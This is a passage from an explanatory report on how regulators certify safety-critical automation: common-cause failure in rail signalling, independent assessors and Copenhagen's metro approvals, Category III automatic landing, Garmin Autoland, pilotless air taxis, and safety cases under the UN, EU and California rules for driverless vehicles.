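βλ = 0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This is 500 times the earlier result and ten times the upper limit for SIL 4. The same fleet would have a double failure about once every 14 years.

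Finding faults sooner reduces the chance of two independent failures overlapping, but has almost no effect on the total once 1% of failures are shared:

| Time a fault stays hidden | Both failed, if independent (per hour) | Both failed, if 1% of failures are shared (per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 24 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

To bring the shared failures down to 10⁻⁹ per hour, the engineers would need β to be no more than 0.01%, meaning that at most one failure in 10,000 is shared. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from records would require 30,000 observed failures of one channel, none of them shared. At one failure per 100,000 hours, that would take three billion hours, as long as testing the 10⁻⁹ target directly. The engineers therefore have to argue for independence on other grounds. Butler and Finelli described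 the same difficulty for separately written programs.

They often estimate β with a checklist that lowers it for measures such as separate cables, different components and protection from heat. The checklist in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has a minimum β of 0.5% for computers, which in this example still leaves a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Real signalling does better partly because many shared faults are harmless. If two computers compare their results many times a second and stop the train whenever they differ, a power surge is dangerous only if it produces the same wrong answer in both. But this comparison does not catch a mistake in the requirements, because two computers built to the same mistaken requirement will agree. Using separate programming teams does not fully solve the problem either, as Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions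 of one program showed.

The calculated failure rate is therefore only as reliable as the assumption about shared failures. A regulator who receives a figure of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ should first ask what value of β the engineers used and how they justified it.

### Who checks the argument

An independent safety assessor, a person or firm outside the design team, examines this reasoning for the regulator. The assessor reads the safety case, audits the developers, inspects the site and reports whether the evidence supports approval. Authorities need this help because they may lack the detailed expertise to approve unattended metros themselves, according to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on MODSafe, a European project on urban rail safety.

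Often the applicant chooses and pays the assessor. For Copenhagen's Cityring line, Metroselskabet hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, with DNV-GL as subcontractor. TÜV Rheinland had also assessed the city's first metro. Its engineers Wigger and Haspel (1998), in *Safety Assessment Of Copenhagen Driverless Automatic Mass Transit System*, recommended making safety part of development from the beginning, and expected this to help the line open on time. An assessor who is involved early can catch a bad design before anybody builds it, but also finds it harder to reject a design after following it for years.

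There are few assessors to choose from. Peter Wigger, one of the two engineers, later coordinated MODSafe, which proposed a model approval process for European metros. The people who write the methods may therefore also assess the railways that use them, although this is not evidence of bias. France adds a check by requiring assessors to have government accreditation, according to *State of the art on Safety Responsibilities and Certification* (Benard, Furlan and colleagues, 2010).

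An assessor's approval usually comes with conditions. In *Safety Assessment Report for the STM-DK Generic Application version 03.00.13*, Lyngby and Johansen (2021) saw "nothing that speaks against approving" the Danish main-line signalling equipment, provided that later projects followed the rules and conditions in its safety case. If a project breaks one of those conditions, the assessment no longer supports using the equipment there.

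### How Copenhagen's metro got its permits

When Copenhagen planned its first metro in the 1990s, Denmark had no law for such a railway. The owner proposed to follow German tram regulations and the CENELEC standards, and the Danish safety authority agreed. Benard and colleagues describe an approval in stages, from preliminary design through detailed design, installation and testing to a trial run and passenger service. At each milestone, the assessor examined the documents and sent a recommendation to the authority, and the project needed the authority's approval to continue. The authority could therefore object to a design while it was still fairly cheap to change.

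The Cityring, now line M3, opened in 2019 after a similar process. Metroselskabet's *Ejerorientering* (2019), a progress report to its owners from that May, sets out the documents and tests. The stages overlapped, but the order was roughly as follows:

1. The contractors submitted 50 design safety cases to the assessor, arguing that the planned railway would be safe.
2. They tested each technical system, then ran 44 tests of the systems working together. Of these, 26 covered fallback or emergency operation and only three covered normal operation.
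3. They submitted 54 as-built safety cases, which had to include the test results and show that the finished railway was safe.
4. The assessor allowed trial runs to begin, at first with restrictions.
5. The company sent the accepted safety cases and the assessor's report to the Danish transport authority.
6. The authority decided on permits for the infrastructure and the trains. The operator also needed approved safety rules and training, a safety certificate and a licence.

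At the end of May, the assessor had accepted 47 design safety cases but only one as-built case, though six had been planned. Another 48 as-built cases were under review, many of them without test results. The company had already postponed the opening, partly because the tests were taking longer than expected. The assessor agreed to read the unfinished cases in parts to limit the delay, but would not give final acceptance until it had the test results.

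The authority granted its final permission on 25 September, four days before the line opened. By then the project had produced 1.4 million documents, according to Metroselskabet. The permission came with conditions, and the company put extra staff in the stations for the first weeks.

This record shows that missing evidence could delay an opening. Much of the evidence arrived late, and the assessor had to accept 53 as-built cases in less than four months as the opening date approached. The number of documents, 1.4 million, is little evidence of safety because nobody can read that many closely. An assessor has to follow selected hazards through the files and judge the rest from what they find.

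France uses a similar sequence of three main files. Benard and colleagues describe a safety definition file that presents the concept, a preliminary safety file with targets and a first hazard analysis, and a final safety file with evidence that the system meets those targets. Construction begins only after the state approves the preliminary file. STRMTG's *Authorisation files*, a set of guides from the French safety authority for guided transport, still includes all three, along with a file for authorising tests. An operator must also update the safety case every ten years and have it independently reassessed. A substantial modification goes through the whole sequence again.

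### Missing hazards and learned software

A calculated failure rate covers only the hazards that analysts have identified, so a hazard they overlook adds nothing to the total, however likely it is. In 2019, for example, a wire broke on an unattended train in Yokohama, and the train ran backwards into a buffer stop because the designers had not provided for that effect of the fault.

Analysts can miss fewer hazards by examining the same equipment in different ways. In 2023 VTT, Finland's technical research centre, used two methods to analyse a tram's doors. The first, preliminary hazard analysis, starts with possible dangers and their causes. In the second, system-theoretic process analysis, analysts look for commands that would be unsafe in some circumstances, such as an order to close the doors while someone is boarding. This can reveal dangers that arise when every component works as designed,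 but neither method shows how many hazards the analysts have missed.

Decades of experience have filled some of the gaps in IEC's list. The list is least reliable for new kinds of systems, for which regulators also have the least other evidence.

Software trained to recognise people in camera images presents a further difficulty. A metro with a closed track can do without it, because doors, barriers and simple sensors deal with most intrusions, but a driverless train on an open main line needs some way to detect obstacles. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026), from a project on such trains, identifies safety requirements for the modules that drive the train and process its information, while a separate team handles perception.

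Engineers can measure how often a learned system misses people in a test set, but the result depends on the pictures they choose. A system that does well in daylight may miss a person lying down in the rain. Its failures depend on what is in front of the train, so they do not occur at a steady hourly rate, as those of an ageing electronic component do. The usual SIL 4 methods for software do not solve this problem, because they require a complete specification, which perception software lacks.

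Adding a second learned system brings back the problem of shared failures. Suppose two systems each miss one person in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same person once in a million cases. If 10% of the misses were shared, both would miss the same person about once in 10,000 cases. Two systems trained on similar images may well have trouble recognising the same people, and engineers cannot determine the shared fraction from the design. They have to test both systems on the same difficult scenes, and they must still judge whether those scenes resemble the ones the train will encounter.

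## Simulation and controlled tests: automatic landing and driving scenarios

Most of the evidence for automatic landing comes from simulators, so aviation authorities have decades of experience in judging whether tests resemble real service. They accept simulation partly because engineers can measure and model the main disturbances, such as wind and uneven ground, and partly because test pilots can check the results in flight.

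### Where and how hard an aircraft may land

An automatic landing system usually follows two radio beams from the airport, one for direction and one for the descent path. Close to the ground, it measures its height with a radio altimeter, which bounces a signal off the surface, and raises the nose to soften the touchdown. The most demanding conditions, called Category III, are those in which the pilots may descend below 100 feet before they have to see the runway, do not have to see it at all, or have less than 1,000 feet of visibility along it.

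American applicants long followed the FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category III Weather Minima* (1999), usually called *AC 120-28D*. In May 2026 the FAA replaced it with *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing*, which keeps the same touchdown limits. The European limits, in EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), are nearly identical. EASA also sets looser limits for a test in which one variable, such as the aircraft's weight, stays at its worst value while the others vary normally.

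| Event | Highest probability per landing | With one variable at its worst (EASA) |
|---|---|---|
| Touchdown less than 200 ft (60 m) past the start of the runway | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown too far along the runway | 10⁻⁶ (beyond 2,700 ft) | 10⁻⁵ (beyond 3,000 ft) |
| Outer wheels more than 70 ft (21 m) from the centreline | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Touchdown harder than the structure's design limit | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
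| Wing tip or engine touches the ground first | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ |

The sideways limit assumes a runway 150 feet wide, so a wheel 70 feet from the centreline is five feet from the edge.

To estimate these probabilities, engineers simulate a large number of landings and draw the conditions for each one at random. They vary the aircraft's weight, balance, flap setting and approach speed, the wind and turbulence, the height and slope of the runway, and errors in the radio beams. Both authorities publish wind models for this purpose. Applicants must also test landings over difficult terrain, such as a runway behind a sea wall, where the surface rises by 20 feet just before the runway, so the radio altimeter reading suddenly drops.

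The FAA does not let applicants reduce the calculated risk by pointing out that pilots will land by hand most of the time. The limits apply to each automatic landing, which must be at least as safe as an ordinary manual landing in which the pilot can see the runway.

### Three million landings or a fitted curve

By the rule of three, an applicant would need about three million simulated landings without a given event to show with 95% confidence that it happens no more than once in a million landings. The wing-tip limit would require 30 million. This was impractical when computers were slower, so applicants ran far fewer landings, fitted a statistical distribution to the touchdown points and used it to estimate the probability of rare cases.

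Suppose the simulated touchdowns average 1,450 feet from the start of the runway, midway between the two limits, with a standard deviation of 250 feet. The near limit, at 200 feet, is five standard deviations from the average. If the touchdowns follow a normal distribution, the aircraft will land short about once in 3.5 million landings, which is acceptable. With a standard deviation of 280 feet, it would land short about once in 250,000 landings, which is too often to pass.

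A fairly small error in the estimated standard deviation is therefore enough to change the result. A thousand simulated landings usually give the standard deviation to within about 4%, which is accurate enough in this example. A hundred landings give it only to within about 14%, so a flight-test programme of that size could not settle the question by itself.

The method also depends on the shape of the curve far from the average, where there are few or no data. Suppose one landing in 1,000 meets unusual turbulence that doubles the spread. The aircraft would then land short about once in 150,000 landings, more than six times the permitted rate. A sample of 1,000 would contain about one of these rough landings, and its touchdown point would probably look ordinary. Engineers can look for such effects deliberately with EASA's tests, which set one variable at its worst.

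Today a developer can simulate enough landings to avoid fitting a curve. If each simulation covers the last minute of flight and runs 100 times faster than real time, one processor can complete three million landings in about three weeks. But the result still depends on how often the wind model produces severe gusts, and running more simulations does not make that model more accurate.

### Checking the simulator in the air

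EASA notes that applicants have typically flown about 100 landings to check a simulation. Engineers compare the recorded path, speed, descent rate and touchdown point with the simulator's output under the same conditions. The FAA also uses about 100 approaches to test whether the system completes at least 95% of them. A hundred flights are far too few to measure a one-in-a-million risk directly.

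The comparison is most important near the edge of the permitted conditions, where a small error in the model is most likely to matter. A typical applicant wants approval for crosswinds of up to 15 knots but cannot control the wind. Both authorities will therefore accept a simulation after at least four landings in winds of at least 80% of the limit (12 knots here), provided the applicant also shows that the system has enough margin near the limit. The FAA also requires the applicant to try its best to find winds at the full limit.

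They also limit how far an applicant can extrapolate from test landings to higher airports, where thinner air makes aircraft land faster. An applicant that has flown test landings at an airport 5,000 feet above sea level may use a validated simulation to claim approval up to 8,000 feet, and one that has flown them at 7,000 feet may claim up to 9,000. At 11,000 feet and above, simulation cannot extend the approval, and the applicant has to fly the test landings there.

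A simulation can still leave out something that happens at airports. In November 2011, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 was landing automatically at Munich when a departing aircraft disturbed the radio beam marking the centreline. The 777 veered off the runway, though nobody was hurt. In thick fog, controllers keep other aircraft away from the transmitter, but the weather that day did not require this. The beam models are based on a transmitter that performs to its standard, so the aircraft's approval depended on an airport procedure.

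### Finishing the landing after a failure

An automatic landing system must land accurately and also cope with a computer failure just above the runway. The FAA defines a **fail-operational** system as one that can complete the landing after any single component fails below a set height. A simpler **fail-passive** system disconnects without disturbing the aircraft's path, and the pilot takes over or climbs away.

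Aircraft makers usually achieve fail-operational landing with three autopilot channels, or with two pairs of computers that check each other. If one channel disagrees with the others, the system ignores it and continues. Below the set height, the system must suppress the alert that it has lost its backup, because distracting the crew could be more dangerous than finishing the landing without it.

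For a fail-operational system, the probability of losing the whole system below 200 feet must be no more than 10⁻⁷ per landing if the system warns the pilots of the loss, and no more than 10⁻⁹ if it does not. These limits are easier to meet because the time is short. An aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute covers the last 200 feet in about 17 seconds. A channel that fails once in 10,000 hours has a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ of failing in that time, which is too high for a system with only one channel. The probability that two independent channels both fail is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. But if 1% of failures affect both channels, the probability rises to about 5 × 10⁻⁹, and the designers must show that the system would detect nearly all of these shared failures and warn the crew. They must also account for hidden faults that were present before the last 200 feet.

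The FAA also requires proof that, after a total loss of the system, the pilot can disconnect it and land safely or climb away.

### How airlines earn lower visibility limits

Certification of the aircraft does not entitle an airline to use it in fog. Under the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018), the airline must show that its own crews, maintenance and procedures are good enough. An airline that has only flown in ordinary instrument conditions, known as Category I, goes through four stages:

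1. It makes 100 landings with the system while the weather is still good enough for Category I. It can move on after successfully completing 90% of them.
2. For six months, it may land when the visibility along the runway is at least 1,200 feet.
3. For another six months, the limit is 700 or 600 feet, depending on the equipment.
4. It may then land in visibility as low as 400 feet, or 300 feet if the aircraft also has a fail-operational system for steering along the runway after touchdown.

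For airlines with more experience, the requirement can fall to as few as 25 landings, with stages of three months. During the landing phase, the airline records every abandoned approach, including the reason and the height at which it was abandoned, and any fault that forces a pilot to intervene.

A hundred landings are too few to assess one-in-a-million events, but the FAA has already addressed those in certifying the aircraft. The trial period can reveal more frequent problems, such as a mechanic who sets up a sensor wrongly or an airport where the beam is often disturbed. The trial begins in weather where the pilots can see the runway in time to correct a mistake, and moves to lower visibility only as the record of landings grows.

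### Garmin's emergency landing system

The FAA first certified Garmin's Autoland on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. A passenger can activate the system with a button if the pilot collapses, or it can activate itself when the pilot stops responding. It chooses a nearby airport based on weather, terrain, fuel and runway length, then flies there, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. It announces its planned actions over the radio but cannot follow instructions from controllers, who have to move other traffic out of its way.

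An emergency automatic landing system is easier to justify than an airliner's landing system because it is usually needed when nobody on board can fly the aircraft. Even if it failed one time in ten, it would save most of the people on those flights. Designers have more difficulty showing that it will not activate by mistake or interfere with a healthy pilot, since those risks exist on every flight.

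The first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system activated automatically and landed the aircraft at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. It transmitted radio messages saying the pilot was incapacitated, but the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, said the two pilots on board were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. They chose to leave the system on and monitor it because of icing, cloud, mountains and uncertainty about what had failed.

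The landing was therefore supervised, and the pilots could have taken over. It is also very weak statistical evidence, because one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. It does show that the whole sequence can work outside a planned test, in weather and traffic that the developers did not arrange.

### A passenger aircraft with no pilot

The EH216-S, made by the Chinese company EHang, is a small electric aircraft that takes off vertically on 16 propellers. It carries two passengers and has no controls for them to fly it. In October 2023, the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) granted it the first type certificate for a pilotless aircraft designed to carry passengers.

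Existing rules assumed a pilot on board, so in 2022 the CAAC published special conditions for this model. The conditions covered the usual subjects, such as structure and power, as well as the data link and ground control station. EHang then had to show compliance through analysis and through laboratory, ground and flight tests. In March 2025 the CAAC gave operating certificates to two companies, which planned to begin with sightseeing flights.

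EHang reported more than 40,000 test flights before certification. Even if all of them had used the final design in typical passenger conditions without a crash, the upper bound on the crash rate, by the rule of three, would be about one in 13,000 flights. Airline passengers would find that risk unacceptable, so the safety case must rest mainly on the aircraft's backups and failure analysis, as it does for other aircraft. The public can read the requirements but not most of the test data, which is normal in aviation.

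It is also unclear whether this counts as unattended operation. Staff at a ground station monitor the flights and can send commands, such as an order to land. If the safety case relies on them to notice a danger and act in time to prevent an accident, they are doing part of the pilot's job from the ground. If it doesn't, the aircraft has to handle a lost link or a failed motor by itself.

### One pilot awake in cruise

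Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly an airliner alone during cruise while the other rests. EASA commissioned a study and concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpit designs, applicants could not show that this is as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

Several of the reasons concern the pilots. The pilot flying may fall ill or doze off with no colleague beside them to notice. The resting pilot needs time to reach the controls and may think slowly for a while after waking, an effect known as sleep inertia. A lone pilot also has no second person to catch errors and cannot easily leave the cockpit to use the toilet. Equipment could monitor the pilot's alertness, but it would have to be reliable enough to replace a colleague's attention.

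The applicant has to show equal safety, so uncertainty was enough to stop the proposal, even though EASA did not prove that it was more dangerous. Airline autopilots fly routine cruise for hours every day, but always with a second pilot present, so those hours provide little evidence about how often that pilot prevents an accident.

### Driving scenarios in European law

For driverless road vehicles, a European approval authority also combines documents, simulation and physical tests. The European Commission allows approval for vehicles that serve a defined area, run a fixed route between two points or park themselves in defined car parks. It divides the situations they must handle into three groups:

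- **Nominal scenarios** are foreseeable situations in which nothing dangerous is happening, such as following another car.
- **Critical scenarios** include rare events and conditions that the system handles poorly, such as heavy rain or low sun shining into a camera.
- **Failure scenarios** begin with a fault in the driving system or another part of the vehicle.

The manufacturer must show that it has covered the relevant scenarios. The authority, or a technical service working for it, checks the evidence and has the vehicle perform some of the scenarios on a track or public road. Tests include staying in lane, responding to a car that cuts in, and stopping for an obstacle that appears when the vehicle ahead changes lane.

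The rule that a car must avoid a pedestrian crossing in plain view shows what such a test measures. Engineers describe the available time as *time to collision*, the time until impact if nobody changes speed. A car travelling at speed *v*, which takes time *t* to respond and then brakes at rate *a*, can stop before the pedestrian's path only if

time to collision ≥ *t* + *v* / (2*a*)

At the rule's top speed of 60 km/h, with a response time of half a second and firm braking of 6 m/s², the car must start to respond about 1.9 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian. A pedestrian walking at 5 km/h is then still about 2.6 metres from the car's path, which on many streets means at the kerb or between parked cars. The dummy on a test track always continues into the road, but most people at a kerb wait, and a car that braked for all of them would hardly move.

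### Whether a simulator is credible

A manufacturer cannot test every combination of speed, weather and traffic on a track, so it runs many of them in simulation. The EU rules require the manufacturer to justify using the results. The authority considers what the simulator can do, how closely its results match measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the particular vehicle and conditions.

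The manufacturer might, for example, brake a real car on a wet track, repeat the manoeuvre in simulation and compare the stopping distances. The cameras would need a separate check, because a simulator can reproduce braking accurately and still generate rain that looks very different from real rain to the perception software. Agreement in one respect therefore does not justify using the simulator for every test.

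The aviation rules are more specific. They give a typical number of flights, a minimum number near the wind limit and a table showing how far the applicant may extrapolate. Road vehicle manufacturers have more freedom to choose what to compare and how close a match is good enough, and the authority has to judge those choices. The UN's draft guidance for its new global rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), also covers simulator credibility and physical tests to confirm the manufacturer's results.

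### Simulating other people

Unlike the wind around an aircraft, a cyclist reacts to what a car does. Developers often test a new version of driving software in simulation by replaying recordings from real roads. If the new version brakes earlier than the car did in the recording, the recorded cyclist continues as if nothing had changed. The simulation may then show a collision that a real cyclist would have avoided, or miss one that the new behaviour would have caused.

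Developers can replace the recording with a computer model of a cyclist who responds, and check that model against ordinary traffic, where there are plenty of data. They have much more difficulty checking the behaviour that matters most, such as a drunk pedestrian stepping out or a driver misreading a robotaxi's hesitation, because these events are rare and vary between places. Authorities have no standard model of pedestrians comparable to their wind models.

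People may also change their behaviour once driverless cars are common. Adam Millard-Ball argued in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (2018) that pedestrians would learn that cautious cars always stop and would step out in front of them more freely. A developer who fits a model to current pedestrian behaviour could then underestimate how often the cars will have to brake for people.

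Simulation works better when the other person's movements are already known. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes within an Autonomous Vehicle Operating Domain* (2021), John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with the company's software. The software avoided all 52 crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. In the 39 simulations where it replaced the other driver, it prevented the collision in 82% and reduced its severity in another 10%. In the rest, another vehicle struck the simulated car from behind.

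These results are good evidence that the software would not repeat many fatal human mistakes. They cannot reveal crashes that only a driverless car would cause, because the simulations were based on crashes between human drivers. The results also depend on the assumption that everyone else would have moved in the same way around a Waymo car.

A regulator who wants an accident rate needs to know how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the car then crashes. Simulation can estimate the second figure if its models are sound. Suppose a car hits the child in 1% of simulated cases in which one runs out from behind a van. If a child runs out like this once in 10,000 hours of driving, the collision rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour; if once in 100,000 hours, it is 10⁻⁷. Engineers testing automatic landing can take the frequency of different winds from decades of weather records. Car developers have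 to measure how often children run into the road by driving on the streets where the cars will operate.

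## Safety cases and audits of the company

In a safety case, the applicant combines hazard lists, calculated failure rates and simulated drives into one written argument that an outsider can check. Road regulators increasingly ask for both a safety case and an audit of the company, because developers keep changing driving software after approval and officials cannot re-examine every version.

Safety cases became widely known through Britain's offshore oil industry. In 1988, explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people, a few weeks after a government inspector had visited and missed the main weaknesses. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that each operator write a safety case for its installation and submit it to the regulator.

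### Claim, argument, evidence and assumptions

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the car does not delay emergency vehicles". The applicant divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or a service record. In the argument, the applicant explains why the evidence supports each small claim and why the small claims together establish the large one. The case also includes assumptions, which the applicant takes as given.

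The argument is the easiest part of a safety case to leave out. A reader given 10,000 test reports without an argument has plenty of evidence but cannot tell what the tests were meant to prove or which ones are missing. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom, so that unsupported claims are easy to spot.

The table shows part of a safety case for a robotaxi that must yield to emergency vehicles. The figures in the table and in the calculations that follow are illustrative.

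| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Within its operational design domain, the car does not delay an emergency vehicle on a call |
| Claim 1 | The car recognises an approaching emergency vehicle early enough to clear the way |
| Claim 2 | It then pulls over, or waits at the junction, without endangering anyone else |
| Claim 3 | If it gets stuck, the company's staff clear the way within two minutes |
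| Argument | A car that notices in time and responds correctly causes no delay, and staff deal with the remaining cases quickly enough |
| Evidence for claim 1 | 3,000 recorded approaches, all recognised at 150 metres or more |
| Evidence for claim 2 | Track tests with a real fire engine, and simulations with varied traffic |
| Evidence for claim 3 | Timed drills with the local fire brigade |
| Assumptions | Local sirens sound like those in the recordings, and the microphones are clean |

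A reviewer would first ask what "early enough" means. Suppose the car needs two seconds to recognise a siren and eight to reach the kerb. If the car is travelling at 40 km/h and an ambulance approaches from behind at 80 km/h, the gap closes at about 11 metres per second, so the car must recognise the ambulance at least 111 metres away. If the car is standing at a red light, the gap closes twice as fast and the required distance is 222 metres. Recognition at 150 metres therefore supports claim 1 for a car moving at 40 km/h but not for a stationary one. The company must find better evidence or narrow the claim.

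The reviewer would also ask how often the car could miss an emergency vehicle. If it has handled 3,000 approaches without a miss, the rule of three puts its miss rate below about one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. At that upper limit, a fleet of 1,000 cars that each meet one emergency vehicle a day would miss about 365 a year, and someone would have to decide whether that is acceptable.

A larger gap is that the claims cover only approaching vehicles. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency crews. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) recounts that cars had driven into active emergency scenes and failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. A parked fire engine may have its siren off, so a car could still drive over a fire hose even if all the evidence in the table is sound.

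NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". The company would need a fourth claim, about staying out of emergency scenes, with its own evidence. In California that could include records of how quickly it redirects its cars when emergency officials order them out of an area. NHTSA set no performance standard in the letter, so the company would have to propose and defend its own.

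### The UN rules of June 2026

Governments adopted the rules on 24 June 2026 as two texts with largely the same technical content, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both also cover Level 3 systems, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, while the Global Technical Regulation is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each of these countries is expected to consider adopting the template and must notify the forum in writing if it decides that it cannot, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

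A type-approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, while national law determines who reviews it under the Global Technical Regulation. Because approvals under Regulation No. 185 are valid abroad, other countries rely on the first authority's work. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the draft's requirements for the competence of authorities also applied to authorities receiving an approval from another country. The United Kingdom's representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting the approval, according to the minutes from GlobalAutoRegs.

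The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system that covers the driving system's whole life, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. Sidley, describing the draft, mentions periodic independent audits, both internal and external. The manufacturer must also test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and present the results in a safety case. Once the vehicles are in service, it must monitor them, ensure they record safety data, and report significant events.

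The drafters relied less on pass/fail tests partly because driving presents too many combinations to test one by one. Suppose an emergency vehicle can approach from four directions at five speeds, in four kinds of light and five of weather, on six road layouts with five levels of traffic. A track team testing 20 combinations a day would need 600 working days to cover all 12,000 for this one manoeuvre, and a software update could invalidate the results. The European Commission gave a similar reason in a recital to its rules on driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex. It said these systems were so complex that tests had to be supplemented with the manufacturer's documentation.

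Manufacturers therefore simulate most combinations, and the assessor judges the simulations, track tests and road driving together. Regulation No. 185 names "coverage, consistency, and relevance" as criteria, according to *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a blog post by Foretellix, which sells testing software. In the ambulance example, coverage would mean including side streets at night. Consistency would mean that the simulator and the track give similar results for the same manoeuvre. Recordings of German sirens would have little relevance to a launch in Tokyo.

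Governments are still working out how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in September 2026 the United Kingdom listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. One assessor could take such a gap as permission to skip a check, while another might invent their own check.

Japan raised a problem with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perceiving the road to deciding how to drive. The fragment above treats noticing an ambulance and responding to it as separate claims. An end-to-end system may have no separate step for recognising the ambulance, so engineers can test whether the car pulls over, but if it doesn't, they have more trouble finding out why. Japan proposed that the forum first identify the issues and then consider whether these systems need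 their own requirements. The FIA, the international motoring federation, called the rules a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology" in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026).

### Competence and capacity

An audit of a safety management system produces evidence about people and procedures. For example, an auditor might pick a complaint from a fire crew and check whether anyone logged it, whether engineers found the cause or only corrected that one location on the map, whether they tested the fix, and whether somebody revised the safety case. A track test would not reveal that a complaint was logged but never followed up.

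Australian rail law relies mainly on evidence about the company, which ONRSR assesses through a "competence and capacity" test before accreditation. Competence is knowing what to do, and capacity is having the people, money and equipment to do it. A metro operator with an excellent plan for evacuating a tunnel lacks capacity if it has too few staff on a Sunday night to carry it out. The operator must also show that it could cover the cost of an accident from its own funds or insurance.

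ONRSR can attach conditions to an accreditation, and can restart its six-month deadline if poor or incomplete documents delay the assessment. Assessing the company suits a system that will change, because a company that can find and correct its own mistakes should still be able to do so after the next software update.

A company's competence is only indirect evidence that its trains are safe. Staff can follow a poor procedure perfectly, and an auditor who checks only whether they followed it will find nothing wrong. Accrediting the company does not endorse its technology, so someone else, usually the supplier and its independent assessor, has to test a driverless metro's doors and train protection.

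### What California asks for

California's DMV finalised new rules on 28 April 2026 that require evidence about both the car and the company. Its *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations* lists five areas that a safety case must cover, including functional safety and safety of the intended function. In car engineering, functional safety concerns faults. Safety of the intended function concerns a system that performs badly even though it has no fault, which NHTSA called a functional insufficiency.

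| Area | A failure involving an ambulance |
|---|---|
| Functional safety | A microphone breaks and the car stops hearing sirens |
| Safety of the intended function | The microphone works, but the software mistakes a siren for music |
| AI safety | Engineers retrain the software on new sirens, and it gets worse at recognising old ones |
| Cybersecurity | An attacker sends the fleet a false order to block a street |
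| Operational safety | A car stops outside a fire station and no remote assistant is free |

The company must also describe 14 core elements. Ten apply even to testing with a safety driver, and these include the intended use, the system's design, its testing, fleet maintenance and the safety management system. The other four apply only when nobody is in the driver's seat: the operational design domain, remote operations, dealings with first responders and misuse by passengers.

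For most elements, the DMV suggests what a description "may" include, but for safety management, remote operations, incident response and what happens after a crash, it lists what the description "shall" include. These requirements are harder to satisfy with general statements of good intent. Among other things, a company must give examples of safety incidents it detected and explain how it handled them. It must also describe how it rehearses its response to incidents and investigates their root causes.

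California DMV staff review the safety case and may consult outside experts, but the rules do not require an independent assessor. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires a company to submit an updated safety case, supported by data from road tests or simulation, when it wants to make certain changes to its permit, such as adding a new area. A company that considers a core element of the safety case irrelevant must explain why.

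An earlier draft required more, namely a "completed" safety case with "sufficient" evidence of "compliance with" the five areas. Commenters, prominently including the driverless-car industry, objected to parts of the draft. No single standard covers automated driving as a whole, so a company could not easily know what compliance would involve. The supporting evidence can also include an enormous amount of technical material.

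The California DMV conceded much of this in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It removed the word "completed" because it agreed that a company keeps refining its safety case throughout the system's life. It also dropped "compliance with", explaining that it wanted manufacturers to state which standards and methods they had used, but was not prescribing one. It asked manufacturers to describe how the evidence supports the safety case, rather than submit all of it. However, it kept all five areas and defended treating AI safety separately, arguing that machine learning brings its own risks.

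The change makes the review manageable but weaker. An official reading a description can see that the company tested 3,000 siren approaches and can ask about stationary cars, but can't tell whether engineers discarded 40 awkward recordings before counting. The DMV can ask for more information, but it has to suspect a problem first.

The DMV has also come to depend more on the safety case. Truck developers persuaded it to drop a proposed requirement for a list of every route their vehicles would use. The DMV said it would judge safety on busy routes from the safety case, regular operating data and the information it can demand about incidents.

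### Where companies certify themselves

American federal law does not generally require a company to submit a safety case before it puts driverless cars on the road. Manufacturers certify their vehicles to federal standards, but nearly all of these cover equipment such as brakes and seat belts. For the driving system, NHTSA's 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, invites companies to publish a voluntary safety self-assessment on 12 subjects, including cybersecurity and testing. NHTSA does not approve these assessments.

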